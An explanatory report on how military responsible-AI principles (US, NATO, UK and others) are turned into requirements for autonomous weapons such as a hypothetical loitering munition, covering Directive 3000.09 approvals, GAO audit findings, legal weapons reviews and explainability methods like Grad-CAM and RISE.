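# Responsible-AI principles for autonomous weapons: how they are put into practice and where human-machine teaming escapes them

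## Autonomous weapons and the principles militaries have adopted

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have used limited versions for decades to shoot down missiles that arrive faster than a crew can react. Image recognition can now run on a small drone, which has extended autonomy to weapons that search for their targets.

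Since 2020 the US Defense Department, NATO, the British Ministry of Defence and several groups of states have published principles for military AI, including AI in weapons. These principles commonly include commitments to make the AI explainable, reliable and governable. Roughly, people should be able to find out why a system produced an output, the system should do what its designers intended in the conditions where people use it, and someone should be able to switch it off when it misbehaves. The Defense Department calls its programme for applying the principles Responsible AI, and the phrase has spread to similar programmes elsewhere. The principles create no new obligations under international law, so their effect depends on how armed forces apply them.

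### What the weapon does

In a hypothetical case, a crew of two launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in hitting it. The crew has set it to search a 5 km by 5 km square for up to 40 minutes and to attack armoured vehicles, which it identifies by camera. The munition sends pictures to the crew over a radio link that an enemy can jam, and the crew can use the same link to order it to break off the attack.

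The munition above the square works in four steps: it senses, classifies, selects and engages. Its camera records the ground continuously, and software trained on labelled pictures scores each object in each frame for how closely it resembles an armoured vehicle. When a score passes a threshold that the developers set, the software selects that object as the target. The munition then engages, which for a loitering munition means diving and exploding.

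The two people chose the place, the time limit and the kind of target, but not the specific vehicle. In 40 minutes the munition may pass over a working tank, a burnt-out one, an armoured ambulance and a tractor under a tarpaulin, and it relies on software to tell them apart.

A remotely piloted weapon could have the same airframe and camera as an autonomous one, but an operator watches the video, picks the target and orders the strike, so an enemy who jams the link also prevents the attack. There is a good deal of middle ground between the two. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy also known as Directive 3000.09, divides it up more carefully than most texts. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if, once activated, it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific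 group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

The example munition is autonomous because the crew chose only a class of target, "armoured vehicles", anywhere in 25 square kilometres. If they had instead seen a column on a road and sent a munition built to attack only that column, the weapon would be semi-autonomous. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Such a missile may have much the same electronics as the example munition, but the two differ in how much ground and time lie between the human choice and the impact.

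The munition belongs to a subclass that the department calls operator-supervised, because its crew can watch and break off an attack. The label describes the weapon's design, so it still applies after an enemy has jammed the link and nobody is supervising the weapon.

A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets for people, who then decide. Suppose the munition's image classifier ran instead at a headquarters, on pictures from reconnaissance drones, and gave an officer a list of probable armoured vehicles, and the officer chose one and ordered artillery to fire. The classifier could be identical, including its errors, but a person would now select the target. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it does not cover this software, but the AI principles do. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence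 and Autonomy*, explain that the "military AI capabilities" in the US-led declaration include weapons, decision support, and even payroll and recruitment software. Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene helped to develop the declaration.

Other governments draw the boundary differently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) states that the country has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop them, and it rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But the ministry accepts that setting a system's operating parameters in advance, with no live supervision, can count as such involvement. On that reading, a crew that fixes a search square, a time limit and a target class may have been involved enough, and a weapon that the US calls autonomous might not be "fully autonomous" by the UK's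 definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still writes that no one agrees on what the term means.

### The law, and the team

Whatever a military promises about its AI, the law of armed conflict already binds it. Many governments call this body of rules international humanitarian law. Three of its rules bear most directly on an attack:

- **Distinction** requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
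- **Proportionality** forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions in attack** require those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the target proves unlawful or the expected harm excessive.

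These duties fall on people and states. A classifier that tells tanks from tractors helps with the first duty, but its score for resemblance to a tank does not estimate who is standing nearby. Someone must judge that either before launch, for every place in the square the munition might strike, or over the radio link while it lasts. NATO and the UK ministry both state that their AI principles do not change these legal duties.

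Human-machine teaming is the joint work of people and a machine on one task, in which each affects what the other does. The crew's settings determine what the munition can find, and the pictures it sends back shape what the crew believes is on the ground. If the display marks a vehicle with a red box that suggests certainty, a tired crew may be slower to break off the attack. The outcome depends on the crew and the munition together, so testing the classifier and the crew separately would not measure it. The UK Ministry of Defence made teaming its default approach to adopting AI because it believes people and machines together give the best results and make problems easier to deal with. Its principles, like those of other militaries, are still mostly about "AI-enabled systems" rather than teams.

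### What the texts promise

The US list came first. In 2019 the *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five principles under the same names in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. *A Closer Look*, from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was to coordinate their implementation, gives the full wording and applies it to both combat and non-combat functions.

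NATO followed in 2021 with six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They are a baseline for allies, some of which already had their own lists. NATO confirmed in a separate text on autonomy that the six apply to AI-enabled autonomous systems, and it kept the same list in its revised AI strategy. The British Ministry of Defence published five principles in June 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

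Texts between states came next. The United States unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The version that other states endorsed that November has ten measures, lettered A to J. The summit also produced a Call to Action. According to the IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*, its signatories undertook to use military AI in accordance with "international legal obligations" and without undermining international security. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, issued a Blueprint for Action. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, issued the Pathways to Action, which REAIM (2026) prints in full and whose stated aim is to turn the earlier principles into practice.

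| Text | Explaining and tracing | Reliability | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC: US principles, 2020 | "Traceable": staff have "an appropriate understanding of the technology"; methods, data sources and documentation open to audit | "Reliable": "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing over the whole life cycle | "Governable": "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" |
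| NATO, 2021 | "Explainability and Traceability": applications "appropriately understandable and transparent" | "Reliability": "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing and certification | "Governability": "appropriate human-machine interaction"; steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | "Understanding": systems and outputs "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | "Reliability": systems "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | No separate principle; "Responsibility" includes "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" |
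| Political Declaration, 2023, text in Steene and Jenks | Methods, data sources and documentation "transparent to and auditable by" defence personnel | "Explicit, well-defined uses"; "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" | "Appropriate safeguards", for example "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" |
| REAIM, 2026 | Explainability and traceability among the "challenges"; "audit trails and documentation across the life cycle" | "Robust testing", with systems tied to "defined use cases" | No clause on deactivation; "loss of control" among the risks |

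The US list has "traceable" where NATO's has "explainability and traceability", which are different properties. A system is traceable if its records (data, design, tests, logs) let someone reconstruct and audit its behaviour. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a given output. Suppose the munition dives on a farm tractor. With good records, investigators could learn which pictures the developers trained the classifier on, which tests that version passed and what score it gave the tractor, but they might still not know what in the picture led to that score.

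NATO includes "explainability" in its heading, but the sentence beneath it, much like the US text, refers to review methodologies, sources and procedures, and to verification and validation, and does not mention individual outputs. The US Defense Department added explainability for weapons in 2023, when Directive 3000.09 called for technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel". Britain's defence ministry is the most candid of the group. It concedes that the "black box" nature of some machine learning makes it hard to explain fully, and accepts instead the ability to audit either the systems or their outputs to a level that satisfies the people accountable for them. That standard is workable for an office tool, but an audit of a munition's outputs depends on what data it transmitted before it destroyed itself along with its target.

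The five texts agree most closely on reliability, where their shared method is for developers to define a system's use and then test within it. Steene and Jenks explain that the vaguer the use case, the more likely a system is to do something nobody intended. But engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does what it should under stated conditions for a stated time, and none of the texts gives a figure for that probability or a procedure for choosing one. "Armoured vehicles, by camera, in a 5 km square" could pass as a well-defined use, but whoever writes the test plan must decide whether it also has to specify snow, smoke or an enemy who paints his trucks.

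The wording on stopping a system becomes weaker with each successive text. The US principles of 2020 commit the department to building AI that can be disengaged or deactivated. NATO's principles list deactivation as one example of the steps people should be able to take. The Political Declaration gives it as an example of how to respond to a failure, and includes such a response only as an example of an appropriate safeguard. The A Coruña document, the latest of the four, omits it. Different groups of states drafted the texts for different purposes, so the changes don't necessarily show a steady retreat, but a government that signed only the A Coruña document has not promised to be able to deactivate its systems.

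### Declaration, memorandum, directive

The same sentence about governable AI has a different force depending on the kind of document it stands in.

A declaration between states is a public statement of what governments intend to do. States that endorse it can expect questions from their peers if they ignore it, but no court will hear a complaint. Steene and Jenks stress that the Political Declaration does not add to any state's legal obligations, and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes it as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation. The REAIM documents are also declarations of this kind. NATO's principles are similar, except that the allies who committed to them also plan and equip their forces together.

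Esper's memorandum, an internal instruction to the Defense Department, made the five principles department policy. On their own, such general principles give a programme manager little to write into a contract, and a later secretary can replace them with another memorandum.

Directive 3000.09 binds the department's own components in far more detail. It applies to the military services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies, assigns duties to named offices, and requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It also reprints the five principles and requires that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with them. For an American version of the example munition, officials would therefore have to follow the "governable" principle. But neither allied governments nor people living in the 25 square kilometres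 can enforce the directive, and the department can rewrite it when it likes. Britain has also moved from a policy paper to more detailed internal rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) traces the development from the principles of 2022 to JSP 936, a 2024 publication that sets policy directives on AI for the whole of Defence.

### Who has signed, and where things stand in late 2026

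Support for the Political Declaration grew fast at first. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. Three weeks later, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number at 47. It had reached 54 by the first meeting of endorsers in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsers include Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, whose absence the South China Morning Post pointed out at the time.

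The number of countries endorsing the summ​it documents rose and then fell. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, counts more than 50 countries behind the 2023 document, more than 60 behind the 2024 one, and 40 behind the Pathways to Action three weeks after the A Coruña summit of 4 and 5 February 2026. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and Pakistan. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list, and this is the first of the three documents that neither the United States nor China has endorsed. Some of the reluctance had little to do with AI. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported from the summit that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries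 hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit.

The United States wrote the first list of principles and led the 2023 declaration, but it stayed out of the latest text. Binding rules are a separate matter for the United Nations. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported that the United States and Russia appeared to oppose treaty negotiations going into a November meeting there.

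National policies are also under revision. In December 2025, officials told the UK Ministry of Defence's ethics advisers that the ministry's approach to AI needed a refresh, which they saw as a chance to reaffirm the principles (UK Ministry of Defence, *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting*, 2025). The direction of the American revision is less certain. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The government had still not published a new version in late September, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that drew on the Washington Post (谭, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, 2026).

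## How a principle becomes a requirement on a weapon

Under the American principle of governability, people must be able to disengage or deactivate military AI that behaves in unintended ways. That principle is too general for an engineer working on the loitering munition to build to. She needs a testable requirement, for example that the munition breaks off its dive whenever the crew's order arrives at least a stated number of seconds before impact. The United States turns the principle into a requirement through two memorandums, a plan, a toolkit and the ordinary paperwork of a weapons programme, and most of the people who handle these documents have no power to stop a weapon.

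### From a memorandum to a test range

| Step | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, February 2020 | Advice from the Defense Innovation Board | Secretary of defense | Five principles as department policy | Nobody: no particular weapon is up for decision |
| Tenets, May 2021 | The five principles | Deputy secretary of defense | Six areas of work and a coordinating council | Nobody |
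| Implementation pathway, June 2022 | The six tenets | The offices and services that the plan names | 64 lines of effort, such as tools and training | Nobody |
| Toolkit, November 2023 | A description of one project | The project's own staff | A record of risks and possible remedies | Nobody: the toolkit is advice |
| Requirements and tests | The military need, Directive 3000.09, any toolkit record | Programme office, contractor, testers | A specification, a test plan and results | Officials who approve the requirements, the budget and the test plan |
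| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Design, test evidence, legal review | Three senior officials, at two points | Approval to develop, then to field | Each of the three |
| Monitoring | Data from weapons in service | The service that owns the weapon | New tests or changes | The service, and the senior officials if a change is substantial |

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the May 2021 memorandum, which MeriTalk described as a roadmap. She reaffirmed the five principles and added six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the AI product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. Unlike the principles, which describe properties of a system, the tenets describe work for the department, and the two lists do not match one to one. A programme manager looking for governability would find some of it under warfighter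 trust, which covers testing and real-time monitoring, and more under requirements validation, the effort to write Responsible AI into a system's requirements.

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 split the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), successor to the JAIC, writes the guidance. The services and agencies carry it out, and find the staff and resources themselves. One of the first lines of effort they completed was appointing Responsible AI leads. By April 2026 the CDAO's records still listed 29 of the 64 as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

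The Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO released in November 2023, is the first of these documents that a project team would use directly. Staff describe their system, work through questions about what could go wrong, and look up ways to deal with it. For the munition, they might record that an enemy can jam the radio link, and plan a test with a jammer. The toolkit's risk guide, posted on Tradewinds, a Pentagon website for buying AI, describes its contents as "recommended practices" that do not replace mandatory rules, so a team that skips the exercise breaks no rule in the guide.

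Written requirements are different, because a contractor has to meet them. Directive 3000.09 gives the CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering the joint task of formulating "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. A programme office then has to write the specification for its own weapon. For the munition, governability might come down to three lines:

- The crew's order to break off works until a stated moment in the dive.
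- The crew's display shows whether the radio link is up.
- The munition ends its mission when it leaves the 5 km square or reaches 40 minutes.

Testers can check all three on a range, and the programme office has grounds to reject a munition that misses any of them. The Pentagon's operational test office must also approve the test plan for the largest programmes and any others it oversees. Once the weapon is in service, its owner must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Someone must therefore collect the pictures and scores that each munition sends back and compare them with the test results.

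If the programme office leaves those three lines out of the specification, the munition may lack a working way to break off an attack, even though the department has adopted the principle of governability. Outsiders can't easily find out how often this happens, which is why the GAO study matters.

### What reached ten projects

Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy, Special Operations Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision), so some of them were probably not weapons.

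NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project had no requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven expected that monitoring. Six had identified risks in operational use.

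Ten hand-picked projects cannot give a rate for the whole department, and GAO warned against using them that way. The CDAO knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. The officials were also describing their own projects, so they had some reason to rate them favorably. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. A project without a specification has no requirements to align with the tenets, so the four answers about requirements may partly reflect how early those projects were. This may also explain some of the uncertainty about monitoring, though data links and storage are much easier to design in at the start than to add later.

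Six of the ten projects had identified operational risks, which is, if anything, the encouraging part of the result, because the toolkit recommends identifying them. The other four might be harmless office tools, or their staff might not have looked for risks.

Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two of the practical complaints. A Marine Corps respondent reported that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, where much weapons work takes place. The Air Force complained that it could see too little of the data or algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. A programme office that cannot see the training data for a munition's classifier will have trouble meeting the principle of traceability.

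The department's central bodies for responsible AI were also in poor shape. The Responsible AI Working Council, its standing forum for these questions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which covers most of the survey period. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. The CDAO division that runs the programme was authorised to have ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring.

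The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October 2026. Czyz pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a department instruction, so officials understood them as important but did not treat them as rules. The survey closed five months before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy changed how the department described Responsible AI, so the answers describe the older programme.

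### Directive 3000.09: which weapons, and whose signatures

Unlike the other documents, Directive 3000.09 sets a point at which named people can refuse a weapon with autonomous functions. The rules that follow come from the latest published version, which the Department of Defense issued on 25 January 2023 to replace one from 2012.

Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, noted that the 2023 version, like the original, did not explain the phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains it using an American white paper of 2018, which describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, situations, and even functions within one weapon.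 Judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't have to involve manual control.

By that measure, the munition's crew exercised some judgment when they chose the square, the 40 minutes and the target class. Whether that was enough depends on what they knew about the area. The same three settings might be appropriate over empty desert but reckless over a town with an army field hospital in it.

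A decent argument for leaving the term open is that one rule would not suit every weapon. When a ship's gun has only seconds to hit an incoming missile, nobody has time to consider each target, so a rule strict enough for the loitering munition would make the gun useless. Tan recounts that American diplomats have defended the vagueness on similar grounds. However, it leaves reviewers with no fixed level of judgment below which a weapon fails.

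More concrete duties accompany the phrase. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its operators intended or, if it cannot, break off or obtain further input from them. Its controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, who must also be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The rule on time and area requires the munition to break off or obtain further input at the edge of the square or at minute 40. It does not clearly require the munition to stop if an enemy jams the link at minute 20, because a munition still inside its limits may be doing what the crew intended.

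Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of officials from the testing, legal, AI and other offices supports them. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told Breaking Defense that the group assembles the "paper package" and that senior leaders make the decision.

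At the earlier point, the officials verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

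The requirements for the ethical principles are less strict than the one for human judgment. Before development, the officials verify that plans exist to keep the AI consistent with the principles. Before fielding, they verify that its deployment and use "will be consistent" with them, which is still a statement about the future. The weapon's capacity to let people exercise judgment must by then "have been demonstrated". The officials could insist on equally hard evidence for explainability or reliability, but the wording does not require it and sets no threshold. Programmes must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, so someone has to decide which levels are acceptable.

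One of the signatures has also become less independent. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering. The official who approves development now supervises the office that writes guidance on testing AI against the principles. The CDAO describes its mission as accelerating the adoption of AI and lists speed first among its three categories of work.

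#### Exemptions and changes

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review, though not the ordinary procedures for acquiring weapons:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only materiel targets (objects and not people).
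- Operator-supervised weapons that select only materiel targets and defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

The example munition fits none of these exemptions, because it searches 25 square kilometres for targets and does not defend anything in particular. But the exemptions depend on intended use as much as on hardware. If the army bought the same munition to circle above a convoy of driverless trucks and attack armoured vehicles that approached it, the munition might count as a supervised weapon defending autonomous vehicles and need no senior signature. Commanders must get approval before switching an exempt weapon to a use outside the exemptions.

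The service that wants the weapon first decides whether an exemption applies. Department guidance must require the service to document its conclusion before development and again before fielding, and the service can ask the working group for advice. People can easily disagree in good faith about whether a weapon is exempt. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then look for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. If they are, the swarm is semi-autonomous and exempt. Otherwise, it should have gone to the three officials.

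An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. Adding supply trucks to the munition's target class would probably count. Retraining its classifier on a few thousand more pictures of the same tanks might not, although retraining can change which errors the classifier makes. Software changes need new testing even if they don't require a new review.

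Horowitz told Breaking Defense that early research falls outside the directive. For smaller programmes, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, so a team may have settled much of the design before the first approval signatures. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a weapon labelled experimental still needs review before it is used in operations.

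#### Waivers

When there is an urgent military need, any of the officials who sign can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no test for urgency and no expiry date for a waiver. The deputy secretary can waive only the review and its two rounds of approval. The duties to test the weapon, design it for human judgment and conduct a legal review are in other parts of the directive, so a weapon with a waiver should still meet them, but it would reach the troops without three senior officials having checked.

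The number of approvals, refusals and waivers is not public. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, the department must send Congress's defence committees an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and a law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires it to notify Congress of every waiver.

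### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The department's previous schedule was much slower. Horowitz explained in 2023 that the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that this deadline had prompted that year's new edition.

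No reliable account of a new version has appeared. Officials may have missed the deadline or finished a text that they have not released, and any changes they made are unknown. The secretary has to notify the defence committees of a change within 30 days and give reasons, so they would hear of it even if the public did not. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best available guide to what a weapon must pass, though it may no longer be in force.

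The order requires Hegseth to make the update consistent with the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for reliable and controllable AI but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." The effect will depend on which barriers count as unnecessary. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) feared that officials would shorten testing. He argued that a hastily fielded weapon could kill American or allied troops, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident so that a host country would close its bases to US forces. He asked whether the department had assessed that risk.

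*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes broadening the directive by treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The directive might then also cover the classifier at headquarters. Tan would keep the existing framework and tighten its definitions.

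Meanwhile Hegseth has been reorganising the offices around the directive. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he issued a memorandum in November to reform the department's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons could qualify for the local defence exemption anyway. For the rest, the 2023 version of the directive requires the senior signatures however a weapon is procured, so faster procurement would not remove that requirement unless the update did.

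### Britain, NATO and France

Britain's counterpart is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's internal rulebook on AI. Joint Service Publications usually have a directive that staff must follow and separate guidance, so JSP 936 has more force inside the ministry than the American toolkit has inside the Pentagon. The ministry also has Responsible AI Senior Officers across its organisations, whose report for 2025 treats good governance as fundamental. In the same passage, the ministry commits itself to getting as much effectiveness and efficiency out of AI as it can, so the officers have two jobs that will sometimes conflict.

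Britain's JSP 936 applies to AI in any defence use, whereas the American Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomy in weapons, with or without AI. The American directive therefore covers an automatic ship's gun that runs on fixed rules from the 1980s, but not the headquarters classifier. In Britain, JSP 936 covers the classifier because it is AI. For software of that kind, Britain has mandatory rules, while the Pentagon relies largely on its principles, a plan and a voluntary toolkit.

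In October 2022, NATO defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board of allied representatives and made a certification standard for responsible AI its first major task. Such a standard could help a Dutch buyer judge a German product, since both countries would check the same things. But allies buy and approve their own weapons, and the board cannot stop any of them from fielding one. Its influence depends on governments writing the standard into their contracts.

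France's Defence Ethics Committee, a standing group of military and civilian advisers, recommended in 2021 that the country renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but allow partially autonomous ones under conditions, including that they stay within limits set by the command. The committee advises the minister and has no veto. As with the British position on "fully autonomous" weapons, the effect of the recommendation depends largely on which category a weapon like the example munition falls into.

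### The legal review of new weapons

All of these arrangements are policies that governments can rewrite, but most countries have a treaty duty to review the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions with more than 170 parties, covers any new weapon, means or method of warfare that a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and France are parties. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 and other Pentagon policies require a legal review anyway, and a preliminary one before formal development.

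A reviewer usually begins by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban blinding lasers and, for their parties, anti-personnel mines. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. The munition's explosive charge is unlikely to raise new problems on any of these questions, so the difficulty lies in its classifier. A weapon that cannot tell a tank from an armoured ambulance may be impossible to aim lawfully in some places. To judge this, the reviewer needs to know how often the classifier confused the two in testing, in which terrain and weather, and how many ambulances the test included.

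The legal review thus depends on the same test programme as the ethical principles. If the testers flew the munition only over open country in summer, the reviewer can say little about its use in a town in winter. She could approve it only for open country, or require the crew to check for medical units before launch. Those conditions have to appear in the manuals, training and orders, since the people in the field may never see the review.

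A negative finding has legal consequences that a poor answer in a toolkit does not. If the law prohibits a weapon's use in all circumstances, the state may not use it, and no deputy secretary can waive that. But the duty to review weapons is weakly enforced. States review their own weapons, Article 36 does not require them to publish the results, and only a minority of the parties are known to have a standing procedure. Its drafters also did not settle when a software change turns an approved weapon into a new one. This hardly matters for a missile that stays the same for twenty years, but engineers might update the munition's classifier every month.

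The review also covers less than the principles do, because it covers only whether using a weapon would be lawful. The law of armed conflict has no general rule that people must be able to find out why a machine chose its target. If tests show that the munition reliably attacks only armoured vehicles in the conditions it is intended for, a reviewer could approve it even if nobody, including its developers, can explain how the classifier tells a tank from a tractor.

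## Explainability: what it would require of the weapon

Explainability requires more than a legal review does, and how much more depends on who has to understand the weapon and why. Directive 3000.09 does not specify who the "relevant personnel" are. For the loitering munition, they would include at least the engineer who looks for faults, the crew who launch it, and an investigator who examines a strike afterwards.

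### Who needs to know what, and when

| Who | What needs explaining | When | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which parts of a picture drive the classifier's scores, over thousands of pictures | Before fielding and after each retraining | Days or weeks |
| Crew, before launch | Where and in what conditions the classifier makes mistakes | While they choose the square, the time limit and the target class | Minutes or hours |
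| Crew, after launch | Why the munition has selected this vehicle | Before the dive ends | Seconds, and only while the radio link works |
| Investigator | What the camera recorded, what the classifier made of it and what the crew saw | After the strike | Weeks or months |

The engineer has it easiest, because she can open the model and rerun it as often as she likes. The investigator has plenty of time but no weapon left to examine. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to present explanations, separates operators of advanced military systems from ordinary users because they need more technical detail. The crew are such operators, but they need that detail before launch, since during a dive they have time for perhaps one picture and a few words.

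All these people work for the armed force that owns the weapon. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, calls openness with such insiders "internal transparency" and finds that militaries are much more willing to promise it than to let outsiders evaluate their systems.

### How the techniques work

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's score. Grad-CAM, a common method, computes the map from the network's later layers, which turn the picture into a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where the network has found a certain pattern. For each grid, it calculates how much the score for "armoured vehicle" would rise if each value rose slightly, and uses the average as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, discards negative values and stretches the result over the picture. The map is only as fine as the grids, so it might mark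 the area around a turret without following its edge.

Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, which a supplier may not give. Other methods need only the ability to change the picture and see how the score changes. RISE, for example, covers random parts of the picture thousands of times, records the score each time, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by staff of the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, applies RISE to a photograph of a whaling ship. Their classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which they treated as fairly civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat". The heat map for the military class was brightest on the harpoon, and an officer who recognised a harpoon could settle whether the ship was military.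 They picked the photograph to illustrate the idea, so the example doesn't show how often a heat map would help.

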